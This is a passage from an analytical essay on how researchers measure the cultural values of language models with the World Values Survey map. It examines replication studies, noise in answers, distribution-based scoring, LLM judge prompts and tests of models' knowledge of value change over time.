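An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad repeated the exercise in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, with twelve models and a map of 88 countries. The models came from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and included GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nine of the twelve were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and none is among the leading models of late 2026.

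Two models refused to answer so often that they could not be placed on the map. Meta's Llama3.1-8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in any of thirty wordings. AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, did not answer the question on national pride. The other ten models, including the four from China, were all on the self-expression side. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), less than 0.4 units from the reference position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the original study, (3.35, 0.50).

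The replication study concludes that the earlier finding of a Western cluster holds up. This is fair for the horizontal axis, but the models are scattered widely around their average. GPT-4o-mini was at (6.05, −1.72) and Qwen2.5-3B, a Chinese model, was at (1.81, 3.96), each more than three units from the reference position. Four of the ten models were on the traditional side of the vertical axis. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence that the models lean toward self-expression than that they resemble Protestant Europe.

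The refusals complicate the usual explanation for that lean, which is that training text determines a model's values. If so, AceGPT-7B should be closer to Arab countries than the other models are. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in its missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, as an illustration only, the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. But they asked every question in English, and a model trained for Arabic might have answered differently in Arabic.

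Their main interest is in how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. For each model and question they calculate a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt, which differ only by chance. The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation over the thirty wordings. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers on abortion varied by 0.88 between runs and 2.05 between wordings, while the models' averages varied by 1.46, so the ratio is (0.88 + 2.05)/1.46, or 2.01.

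A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had one. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. More models exceeded 1 on national pride than on any other question, which is unsurprising because the prompt describes a person without a nationality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well overall, but its answer on homosexuality differed from its first one in 25 of 29 other wordings.

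These results make it hard to say which of two models is more Western, but they are less of a problem for comparing a model with a country such as Jordan. Despite its name, σ_culture measures how much models differ from one another, and the ratio doesn't include differences between countries. Suppose nearly all models answer 8 or 9 on a ten-point question, so their averages vary by 0.5, and one model's own answers vary by 1. Its ratio is 2, and we can't reliably tell it from the other models. But if a country averages 2 on the same question, the model is still about six points away from it.

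Averaging over ten wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, also removes some of the noise from phrasing. But all ten had the same neutral tone, and averaging can't correct an error that every wording shares. Nguyen and Ahmad tested the effect of tone by adding a friendly set of prompts ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and a combative one ("Answer the following survey question directly and decisively"). Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both tones pushed the models further toward self-expression and secular-rational values.

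The 2.41 units are measured on Nguyen and Ahmad's own map, where a unit may not be the same size as in Tao and colleagues' work. Nguyen and Ahmad standardized country averages rather than individual answers. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so the same answer from a model can count as further from the mean. Still, they report that shifts of this size are comparable to the distances between countries on their map.

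When a model shifts by s units on the map, its distance from any country changes by at most s, so two countries can swap places in the ranking only if their distances from the model differ by less than 2s. Luxembourg was 0.59 units from GPT-4o, and a move of 0.4 units toward it would put it ahead of Finland. For Jordan to overtake Finland, the model would have to move at least 1.95 units, roughly toward Jordan, but the changes of tone mostly moved models the other way.

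It is therefore fairly safe to say that GPT-4o's default answers are far from Jordan's, but there is very little reason to conclude that Finland is the society it serves best. In the original results, too, the four models in the table have four different nearest countries, but Jordan is the farthest from all of them.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when drawing conclusions about culture. This would remove four of the ten questions for a typical model. But each model would lose different questions, so the models' positions would no longer be on the same map. Nguyen and Ahmad also acknowledge that their ratio tests only reliability. Even if a model gave the same answers every time, those answers could be weak evidence about culture or about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

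Tao and colleagues warned that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in conversation. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) instead presents models with situations built around the same ten indicators and converts the probability of an answer to the survey's scale. For instance, a probability of 0.5 becomes 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The study changes how researchers obtain the answers but still combines the results into coordinates on the map's original two axes.

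### Comparing answers question by question

Researchers can also leave out the map and compare a model's answers with a country's on each question. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) does this by comparing the distribution of a model's responses with opinion data from whole populations.

Comparing averages can miss differences in how answers are distributed. If half of a country answers 1 on abortion and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half has the same average, although it never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave. Because the map uses averages, this question would count as a perfect match.

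Johnson developed one of the more elaborate methods of this kind, the World Values Benchmark, at Google in 2022 and 2023. She tested LaMDA and PaLM, two early Google models that are no longer in service. The benchmark works in four steps:

1. Rewrite each survey question in 6 to 20 ways.
2. For each version, obtain the probability that the model assigns to every permitted answer, and average these over the versions.
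3. Correct for phrases that the model favours whatever the question.
4. Compare the resulting distribution with the answers of each country's respondents.

The rewriting was necessary because single prompts gave erratic results. When Johnson asked LaMDA how important family was, it called its family "super important". When she asked how "important or not important" family was, it answered in one reply that it would choose its friends over its family.

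The correction in the third step can change results a great deal. Suppose a model gives "very important" a probability of 0.6 and "not important" 0.4 when asked a question, but gives the same phrases 0.75 and 0.25 in neutral contexts. Dividing the first pair by the second yields 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to one-third and two-thirds, so "not important" becomes the more likely answer. Johnson argues that this removes the model's habitual preference for certain phrases and reveals the effect of the question. That is reasonable, but in one passage she describes replacing that preference with one taken from the human survey. If she did that, the correction would pull the model's answers toward the data she then compares them with.

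Her main measure for the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of a country's respondents who chose answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over all the answers. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It is especially sensitive to minority opinions to which the model assigns very low probability. In Johnson's example, 12 percent of French respondents thought abortion was always justifiable, but PaLM gave that answer a probability of only 0.5 percent. This answer adds 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.005), or about 0.38, to the divergence. If 56 percent of respondents had chosen it and the model had given it a probability of 44.5 percent, the gap would be the same size but would add only about 0.13.

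On individual questions about belief in hell, abortion, and whether freedom matters more than security, PaLM's answers were closest to those of the United States. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, they were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam. But when Johnson combined its answers to the ten map questions using the published weights, PaLM landed near Spain and Luxembourg.

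A model can share a coordinate with one society while matching another's answers on more questions, because a coordinate is a sum. For example, an axis might add up three standardized answers with equal weights. If the United States scores −1 on each and Spain scores 0 on each, their totals are −3 and 0. A model with scores of −1, −1 and 2 matches the United States on two questions and Spain on none, but its total is 0, so it has the same position on the axis as Spain.

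The study's design may also have contributed to the contrast. Johnson didn't include Spain or Luxembourg in the comparisons on single questions, so PaLM could not have come out closest to either. Of the four single questions, only the one on abortion is among the ten that determine a position on the map, so the two results rest mostly on different questions. Johnson treats the two results as two views of the same model and warns against using the benchmark to rank countries.

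The choice of measure also matters for question-by-question scores. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 survey questions to four small models and compared their answers with those of six populations. He used two measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average squared difference between the model's answers and the population's average, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two correlated at only 0.47.

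How the answers were obtained made an even larger difference. When Libovický had a Mistral model explain its reasoning first and drew many answers at random, its squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he took only the most probable wording, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the two human populations that differed most. Every model differed more from Americans when he used the most probable wording than when he drew answers at random. Tao and colleagues also relied on the most probable answer, so some of their distances may be too large, though they used other models and fewer questions.

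### The choice of questions

Scoring question by question removes the axes, along with their rotation, weights and pole names. A list of divergences does not identify one society as more "rational" than another. The comparison also does not require measurement invariance, as long as it is limited to the answers themselves. A researcher can still sort countries by divergence, but the resulting order measures closeness to the model, as it does on the map.

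The selection of questions still acts as a hidden set of weights. If eight of a benchmark's ten questions concern religion, a model that gives secular answers will seem far from religious countries even if its answers on nearly every other subject match theirs. Johnson chose her questions partly because they belonged to the map or correlated above 0.75 with one of its axes. The axes therefore still influence the score, because questions that correlate with them tend to separate countries in much the same way. She also favoured questions on which the United States differs from similar countries, which makes a resemblance to Americans easier to detect but gives American peculiarities extra influence on the overall score.

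Scores that treat each question separately also don't measure how opinions are related. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers correlated, both among people and across repeated runs of a model, and calculated the distance between the two patterns. This distance was at most 0.95 between human populations. It was 1.62 for the Mistral set-up that matched Americans' average answers so well, which shows that a model can agree with a population on each question without resembling any plausible group of people in it.

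Branco and colleagues have a more basic objection. They think a group's culture is whatever its members regard as their own, and that survey statistics are largely irrelevant. Their example is fado, a Portuguese style of song that people in Portugal love whatever their level of education. Survey questions about God or petitions can't show whether a model knows what fado means to them.

This is a good reason not to call a survey score "cultural alignment" without qualification. But knowing about a culture is different from sharing its typical opinions, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. A model could discuss fado expertly with a devout woman in Porto and still give advice about abortion that she finds appalling.

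## How AI studies describe the axes and use them as labels

AI papers that use the cultural map often explain its axes in a sentence or two. Some studies also put these sentences in a prompt for another model, which uses them to label text. Six papers illustrate the range of uses, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how common each use is.

### What the papers claim about the axes

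*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* mentions the axes only in its summary of earlier research and does not use them in its measurements. It compares three models with survey respondents in three countries using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one set of answers into another, measured in steps on the response scale. If every respondent answers 1 on a four-point question and the model always answers 2, the distance is one step out of a possible three, or 0.33. Reversing the response scale does not change the result. The worst match, at 0.436, was between a Chinese model and Chinese respondents. This finding does not rank societies in any of the three senses.

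Johnson plots a model on the map but rejects the idea that positions on it can be ranked by worth. She argues in her thesis that an evaluation should describe the values a system expresses rather than prescribe the ones it should have.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* calls secular-rational and self-expression values the "positive pole" of its scale and traditional and survival values the "negative pole", which suggests approval of the former. A score P near 1 means that the model prefers the positive option. Swapping the names would turn every P into 1 − P and change nothing else, so the names are harmless in the formula.

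They could matter more in the prompt that produced the test scenarios. It instructs one of Google's Gemini models to write situations in which a character must choose between a "Low Value" and a "High Value". It labels teaching children independence as high and teaching them obedience and faith as low. For the happiness question, the low value is "not very happy" and the high value is "very happy". Few people value unhappiness, so a fair dilemma about it seems hard to write. Still, two human annotators and a Claude model checked the 300 test scenarios for relevance, neutrality and realism, and passed 296 by majority vote.

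Other work favors the middle of the map. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to represent each of eight countries and had pairs of models negotiate over contentious topics. The researchers call the map's origin the "neutral point". When further training on the negotiations brought two models closer together on the map, the researchers described the result as more balanced and moderate.

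But the origin depends on which countries took part in the survey. Suppose three countries average 4, 6 and 8 on the importance of God, so the midpoint is 6. If a country with an average of 10 joins, the midpoint becomes 7, and the country that averages 6 moves from neutral to the secular side, although its answers haven't changed.

The idea that some societies are at a later stage of development than others appears mostly as a hint in the papers that steer, train or judge models. The negotiation paper introduces the World Values Survey as a study of how values relate to social and political development, without claiming that poor countries will follow rich ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the secular-rational pole as an emphasis on "reason and social change", though none of the map's ten questions is about social change.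 This description makes the opposite pole sound static, which was Tipps's complaint about the word "traditional".

### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied whether developers can learn what different people want from a chatbot. Developers often show people several responses, ask which one they prefer, and train a model on the choices. This works only if the responses differ in ways that people care about. For example, a religious person who writes about struggling with a loss might want a response that mentions their faith. If all the responses are secular, that person will pick the best secular one, and the data won't show that they wanted something else.

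The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a question about who the Normans were or a plea for help talking to one's mother. For each request, they chose among four short responses. Two represented opposite poles of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. For 70 percent of the requests, the dimension was one of the map's two axes.

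A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person who chose two secular-rational responses and one balanced one would score (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models, since superseded, and used GPT-4o as a judge to compare each answer with the balanced response.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression quarter of the chart, while people's scores in every country were spread around the middle. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap by taking the lowest model score on each axis and counting the people who scored at least that high on both, which came to 41 percent.

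The coding can be reversed, so a score is not a mark out of one. If s is a person's score and m is the lowest model score, swapping the poles changes these scores to 1 − s and 1 − m. The condition s ≥ m then becomes 1 − s ≤ 1 − m, which the same people meet, so the overlap is still 41 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also give a reason for using these axes that doesn't depend on either pole being better. They wanted to establish a "strong negative result". The axes are broad and track common political divides, so a method of collecting preferences should at least be able to detect differences along them. If it can't, it is unlikely to detect subtler differences.

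The evidence about the models is stronger than the evidence about people. The main analysis leaves out choices of Llama's default answer, because that answer usually leaned toward self-expression or secular-rational values and so gave those poles a second option. This correction is sensible, but it removes 61 percent of Americans' choices and 35 percent of Indians'. If the two axes had equal numbers of requests, each participant saw about seven per axis, and an American's score on an axis rests on about three choices. Someone who picked three times at random among the remaining responses would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30 percent of the time, so some of the variety within each country could be due to chance.

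The scoring may also exaggerate how extreme the models are, because the judge almost always had to pick the more secular-rational or more self-expressive of two responses. A model whose answers were only slightly more secular than the balanced responses could score close to 1. A person with equally mild preferences might choose the balanced response each time and score 0.5.

The results on sampling depend less on these details. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given value. When they drew the responses independently, 15 percent of the sets included a traditional response and 30 percent a survival response. They then asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", without mentioning the axes. The shares rose to 60 percent for traditional responses and 53 percent for survival responses, so the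 models could write such responses but rarely did so unless asked for diverse values.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models toward each of the four poles in turn. Fine-tuning on independently drawn responses barely moved the models, and the judge preferred the tuned version to the original only about half the time. After fine-tuning on the varied sets, the judge preferred the tuned version about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Training toward all four poles shows that the researchers did not treat one as the goal, and they say they don't advocate deploying models optimized for a single pole.

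### The description given to the judge

In these training experiments, the judge picked the preferred responses and also graded the finished models. In one training method, its verdicts were the reward. Its instructions therefore directly affected what the models learned. By contrast, people made the 233,319 comparisons in the dataset that Meta released.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, used almost the same instructions for another purpose. They wanted to find out whether a model's values change when it learns something apparently unrelated, such as mathematics. GPT-4o compared the model's responses with fixed reference answers before and after training, and Chen and colleagues called the change "value drift". The main part of their system uses Schwartz's theory of values, but one experiment puts the drift into a reward:

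R = accuracy + (1 − drift)

where accuracy is the share of mathematics questions the model answers correctly. A change that raises accuracy by 0.02 and drift by 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.03. For the larger of two models, ordinary training produced a drift of 0.077 and their method 0.044, with almost the same accuracy.

Drift in either direction lowers this reward, so it favours the model's starting position rather than either pole. It would penalize a model that began near Finland on the map and moved toward Jordan, although a study of cultural bias might count the same movement as an improvement.

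VISA's instructions derive from the World Values Survey's website. Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that they took their descriptions of the axes from the site, and Chen and colleagues adapted their method. The descriptions were written to explain a chart of countries to the public, but the prompts use them as rules for labelling a chatbot's paragraphs. The prompts refer to "these societies" and associate self-expression with "rising" demands for participation. "Rising" describes a change in a society over time, which a single response about travel or wedding toasts cannot show.

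The table compares the description in the VISA prompts with the ten survey questions that define the axes.

| Pole | In the description, with a matching survey question | In the description only |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Religion, deference to authority, national pride | Parent–child ties, stability, long-held norms |
| Secular-rational | Less emphasis on religion and authority, individual autonomy (as independence in children) | Reason, acceptance of social change |
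| Survival | Economic and physical security, low trust, low tolerance (as disapproval of homosexuality) | Ethnocentric outlook |
| Self-expression | Participation in decisions, LGBTQ+ equality (as acceptance of homosexuality) | Environmental protection, celebration of foreigners, gender equality |

Happiness is missing from the description. This is probably an improvement, since a cheerful tone shouldn't count as a value.

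Zhang and colleagues changed the wording further for their training experiments. That version adds "scientific evidence" to the secular-rational pole, although Inglehart and Welzel found that faith in scientific discoveries goes with survival values. It also lists individual autonomy under both secular-rational and self-expression values. A response that praises personal choice can therefore score on both axes, so the judge's scores on the two axes could be correlated partly because of its instructions.

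### How a description could tilt the verdict

The description given to the judge presents the self-expression end of the horizontal axis more favorably than the survival end. It associates survival values with "a relatively ethnocentric outlook" and little trust or tolerance, and self-expression values with equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions. Most chatbot developers would want their product to have the second set of qualities and would be embarrassed by the first.

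One could just as easily describe the same poles in a way that favours survival values, by saying that they stress thrift, safe streets and caring for one's own family, while self-expression values put personal fulfilment ahead of public order and stable prices. This description would be no fairer than the original.

Swapping 0 and 1 would not correct this tilt, because distrust and intolerance would still be attached to survival values. One way the tilt could affect the labels is by leading the judge to treat the question as one about quality. Suppose two responses about the Normans express neither survival nor self-expression values, but one is warm and the other curt. A judge that associates self-expression with admirable qualities might choose the warm one.

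The judge could also misread a response that combines features from both lists. For example, if a user asks how to make her street safer, a response might suggest better lighting and a neighbourhood watch that includes the immigrant families on the block. This response prioritises physical security and also shows trust and tolerance. The instructions place these on opposite sides, so the judge has to decide which matters more, but the prompt contains no guidance on how to do so.

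The effect could be more serious in training. A developer who wants to serve people worried about money and crime might reward responses that the judge labels as closer to survival values. Because the judge's instructions associate these values with distrust and ethnocentrism, the model could earn a higher reward by sounding suspicious of foreigners. Users who wanted practical advice about savings would then get responses based on a stereotype of them.

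Zhang and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy. On the responses shown to participants, its choices matched the researchers' labels in 88 to 91 percent of comparisons on the horizontal axis and 80 to 84 percent on the vertical one, depending on the language. For the training version of the judge, the figures were 78 and 86 percent of 120 comparisons, respectively. They also ran every comparison in both orders, in case the judge was biased towards the first response.

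These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they don't test the wording of the description. The researchers selected the participants' responses partly because the poles were clearly distinct, so these responses are easier to label than ordinary text. Human labellers who share the description's assumptions would also agree with a judge that follows it. The direction of the errors matters too. If 50 of 100 responses lean toward self-expression and the judge makes ten mistakes, all in that direction, it will label 60 as leaning that way.

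Researchers could test the effect of the wording directly by giving the judge the same pairs of responses with different descriptions of the axis and counting how many verdicts change. Neither paper includes such a test in its account of its judge, so it is unknown whether the wording biased these results. Any bias might be small, particularly for responses that clearly represent one pole.

### From countries to a single response

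The prompts largely reflect correlations in the survey data. Questions about trust and attitudes to homosexuality help define the horizontal axis, and countries whose people put economic security first tend to score lower on both. The World Values Survey can reasonably describe countries this way, but the judge is given only two pieces of text.

In a hypothetical country A, 80 of 100 people trust strangers and 20 put security first, while in country B, 20 of 100 trust strangers and 80 put security first. Trust is lower in the country where more people put security first, but within each country, it is equally common among people who put security first and people who don't.

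| | Put security first | Of these, trust strangers | Don't put security first | Of these, trust strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| Country B | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Both countries | 100 | 32 | 100 | 68 |

A person in country A who puts security first has an 80 percent chance of trusting strangers, the same as anyone else there. Security goes with distrust in the bottom row only because the two countries differ in both. Anyone who inferred from this person's concern for security that she was distrustful would probably be wrong.

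The real survey data are less extreme, but the link between individual answers is weak. Inglehart and Welzel's loadings for individuals are 0.44 for trust and 0.59 for post-materialism, an index of whether people put order and stable prices first. The axis therefore implies a correlation of about 0.44 × 0.59, or 0.26, between the two. Squared, this means that one answer could account for about 7 percent of the variation in the other. Part of even that may reflect differences between countries, as in the example, because the data pool people from many countries.

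*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* reports that altering a model's internal activity to move it along one axis of the cultural map also moved it along the other, typically by 70 to 80 percent as much. The paper suggests that this may mirror human values, because countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474. But a correlation between countries may not hold between individuals. The method that Tao and colleagues used makes the two scores uncorrelated across all individual respondents. If country averages from this method correlate positively, the scores must on average correlate negatively within countries to cancel this out. A correlation between countries therefore can't explain why a model's individual answers move along both axes together.

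A person's survey answer can also differ from what they would say or choose in a particular situation. The same paper compared the survey answers of 65 people in Vietnam with their choices in matching scenarios. For six of the ten survey questions, at least one statistical test found a significant relationship. With only 65 people, the tests could easily have missed weaker relationships for the other four, but it may also be that some scenarios don't measure what the questions measure. In one scenario, meant to reflect the importance of religion, people vote on whether a company should replace religious holidays with days that employees choose for themselves. A devout Muslim in a mostly Christian company might vote for the change so that she could take Eid off.

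Meta's larger survey found a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues report that the axes did not explain differences between the five countries in people's choices of chatbot responses, even though the axes exist because they separate countries well. They suggest that everyday requests were too far from the questions behind the axes, which cover God, abortion and national pride. The countries would also look alike if some of the choices were close to random.

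One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples shows how little a label may tell us about a response. They asked a small Llama model to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, in English and in Hindi. The English version mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity. The Hindi version said that Wikipedia saves time, that its free information removes economic barriers, and that its articles are checked for neutrality and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate how some models' responses shift toward survival and traditional values in Hindi. Yet the Hindi version also praised people around the world for working together, and it contained nothing ethnocentric or distrustful.

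Researchers labeling such texts could ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether a response prioritizes saving money or whether it is hostile to foreigners. They could then check whether the two features occur together in chatbot responses, instead of telling the judge in advance that they do.

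## Whether language models reproduce the story of one-way change

Researchers who call one end of an axis "modern" are making a claim about societies. The language models they test may have learned similar claims from their training text, but whether a model ranks societies is a separate question from whether the study does. A researcher could plot Jordan and Sweden without ranking them and still find that the model predicts that Jordanians in 2040 will answer as Swedes do now. Another researcher could think Jordan is backward and find that the model estimates Jordanians' answers accurately, without shifting them in any direction.

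A language model could reproduce an order in time by treating every society as moving toward secular-rational and self-expression values, or an order of worth by rating people in some countries as more moral or more intelligent than people in others. Researchers have tested for these separately, with different models and questions.

### Asking models about the past

Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp tested models' knowledge of change in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026). They used four WVS waves, with interviews from about 1999 to 2023, and kept countries that took part in the latest wave and at least two of the others. This left 40 countries, 14 surveyed in all four waves and 26 in three. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus.

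The researchers asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, rather than to answer the questions itself. They repeated every request ten times and averaged the results. One version of the prompt described only "a population of adults", another named a country, and a third named both a country and a year, as in "adults living in Argentina in 2017".

Unlike the published map's axes, those of Daryani and colleagues are plain averages of standardized answers, without weights from a factor analysis. The researchers also counted four child-rearing questions (independence, determination, religious faith and obedience) as separate items, so these make up half of the vertical axis, whereas on the published map they form one of its five indicators. When a country's surveys lacked a question, the researchers left it out for that country, so Iraq's position rests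 on eight of the thirteen items, which don't include the importance of God. The scale also differs, with the average country only 0.40 units from the centre, so these distances can't be compared with the 4.10 units that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan.

To classify each country's path, Daryani and colleagues calculated its straightness:

straightness = distance from first to last position / total length of the path

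A country that moves 0.3 units to the right and then 0.2 back to the left has travelled 0.5 units and ended 0.1 from where it started, so its straightness is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The researchers also resampled the respondents 2,000 times to get a range of plausible values for each country.

| Path | Rule | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Directional (10) | Whole range above 0.7 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
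| Reversing (6) | Whole range below 0.5, plus two further checks | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Stable (4) | Path shorter than 0.13 units per decade | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
| Ambiguous (20) | All others | Among them the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Nigeria |

The further checks required that the reversal be sharp and that a similar one appear in Welzel's later value indices. Vietnam failed the second check, so it was classed as ambiguous. A reversal can be a fall followed by a rise or a rise followed by a fall, so these six countries did not necessarily end up more traditional.

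Some of the labels depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. If the threshold for stability were 0.16 instead of 0.13, at least twelve countries would count as stable, including Japan. The overall direction is clearer than the individual paths, since nearly every country in the sample ended closer to the secular-rational and self-expression poles than it began. This is compatible with the widening gaps that Jackson and Medvedev found, because countries can move the same way at different speeds. A model that predicted one-way change would therefore usually get the direction right.

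### What the models got right and wrong

The models were fairly accurate when the prompt named the country, placing countries an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed positions, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when it named no country. They did best on Iran (0.09) and worst on Thailand (0.40), with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also among the five worst. Most of these East and Southeast Asian countries have languages with a lot of text online, so a shortage of training text is probably not the whole explanation.

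| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from latest survey | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Average error toward self-expression | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.118 |
| Average error toward secular-rational | −0.047 | −0.049 | −0.046 | 0.067 |
| Share of real change captured, directional countries | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Movement given to stable countries (actual 0.097) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.145 |
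| Gain from having the steps in the right order | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows come from prompts that named only the country, and the others from prompts that also named the year. The share of change and the movement of stable countries are medians.

All four models understated how far the directional countries had moved. They also showed more movement in the stable countries than the surveys did, but there were only four stable countries, so this could easily be chance. The models' overall movement was within 90 degrees of the true direction for 83 to 92 percent of the 36 countries that were not stable, but a model could achieve this by moving every country up and to the right.

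Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models reproduced the timing of each country's changes. They compared each country's step between two surveys with the model's step for the same years, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They then shuffled the model's steps across periods and repeated the comparison.

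Suppose a country moves right between its first and second surveys, then up by the same amount between its second and third. One model moves it diagonally both times, and another moves it right and then up. Both models get the overall direction exactly right, but only the second gets the timing right. Swapping each model's two steps lowers the second model's cosine with the country's actual steps from 1 to 0 but leaves the diagonal model's at 0.71.

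For Gemini, the average cosine was 0.40 with the steps in order and 0.28 after shuffling. Claude's gain was smaller and only just statistically significant, and the gains for GPT and Qwen were not significant. Most countries had only two steps, which can be rearranged in only one way. In the 14 countries with three steps, Gemini, Claude and GPT all scored significantly higher with the steps in order, but Qwen did not. Gemini was the only model to pass every version of the test.

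The models did worse on the reversals. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path for a country turned at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the actual distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model met both conditions: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. In three more cases, the turn was sharp enough but the movement was too small. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for example, turned 150 degrees, close to the actual 146, but covered only 19 percent of the actual distance.

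Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence that the models had learned about the reversals. If every step had pointed in a random direction, about eight of the 24 turns would have been at least 120 degrees. The median turn is more informative. It would be 90 degrees for random steps, and it was about 155 in the six countries' real data. Claude's median was 128, but GPT's was 37, Qwen's 41 and Gemini's 58, so those three tended to keep countries moving the way they were already going.

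### One-way change or a blurred picture

We would expect missed reversals if a model represented every society as moving in one direction. The movement attributed to stable countries may also be in that direction, but Daryani and colleagues report only its size.

The other errors fit this explanation less well. All four models captured only part of the change in the directional countries, whereas a simple bias toward modernity should make them exaggerate it. Three of the models also placed countries slightly too close to the traditional pole, whereas the bias should place them too far up and to the right. That shift was small, and for Claude it was barely significant when the prompt named only the country and not significant when it also named the year.

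Qwen comes closest to reproducing the story of one-way change. It placed countries too near both of the supposedly modern poles, did not capture when changes happened, and never turned sharply where a country had really reversed direction. It also captured the most movement in the directional countries, but still moved them only about two-thirds as far as they had really gone. Claude fits the story worst because it often changed a country's direction but seldom moved it far.

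Another possibility is that a model's picture of a country blends text from many years. Blending would make change look smaller and smooth out reversals. It would also make the picture somewhat out of date, which is consistent with the models' answers when the prompt named no year. Claude's answers best matched a survey that was on average 7.0 years older than the latest one, and for Gemini the average gap was 4.5 years.

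Three models placed countries too close to the traditional pole. An outdated picture of those countries would explain this, since most have moved away from that pole. But models with an outdated picture should also have placed countries too close to the survival pole. On average none did, and three placed them significantly too close to the self-expression pole. Perhaps the models' own lean toward self-expression affects their estimates of other people's answers, but this study can't show whether it does.

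Daryani and colleagues worry that a model which gives a society nearly the same values for 1999 and 2023 makes a temporary position look like part of the society's nature. The idea that a society's values are fixed is almost the opposite of the story of one-way change. Someone who thinks Jordanians are traditional by nature doesn't expect them to become like Swedes, as a believer in stages would, though both may describe Jordan today in the same words.

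The study also can't show that the models lack better information. As Daryani and colleagues point out, a model may have learned a country's history without being able to use it when a prompt only mentions a year. Asking about the future would test the one-way story more directly. If a model predicted that nearly all of the 40 countries would move up and to the right by 2040, including those that had recently been moving the other way, that would be much stronger evidence for the story than a missed reversal.

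### What ordinary people believe about development

If models do rank societies by stage, they may have learned to do so from people. *Knowledge and beliefs about national development and developmental hierarchies* (Thornton, Binstock and colleagues, 2012) examines how widespread such rankings are. Its lead author, Arland Thornton, also criticized the habit of reading history sideways. In 15 surveys between 2004 and 2009, interviewers in 13 countries, including Albania, Egypt, Malawi, Nepal and the United States, asked people to rate countries' development on a scale up to 10, without defining "development".

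People in very different places gave similar ratings. The United States' average rating was between 8.4 and 9.5 in every survey, Japan's was between 7.2 and 8.8, and the Central African Republic's was between 3.1 and 5.6. Thornton and colleagues compared the averages with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation ranged from 0.75 in Bulgaria and Lebanon to 0.97 in Iran.

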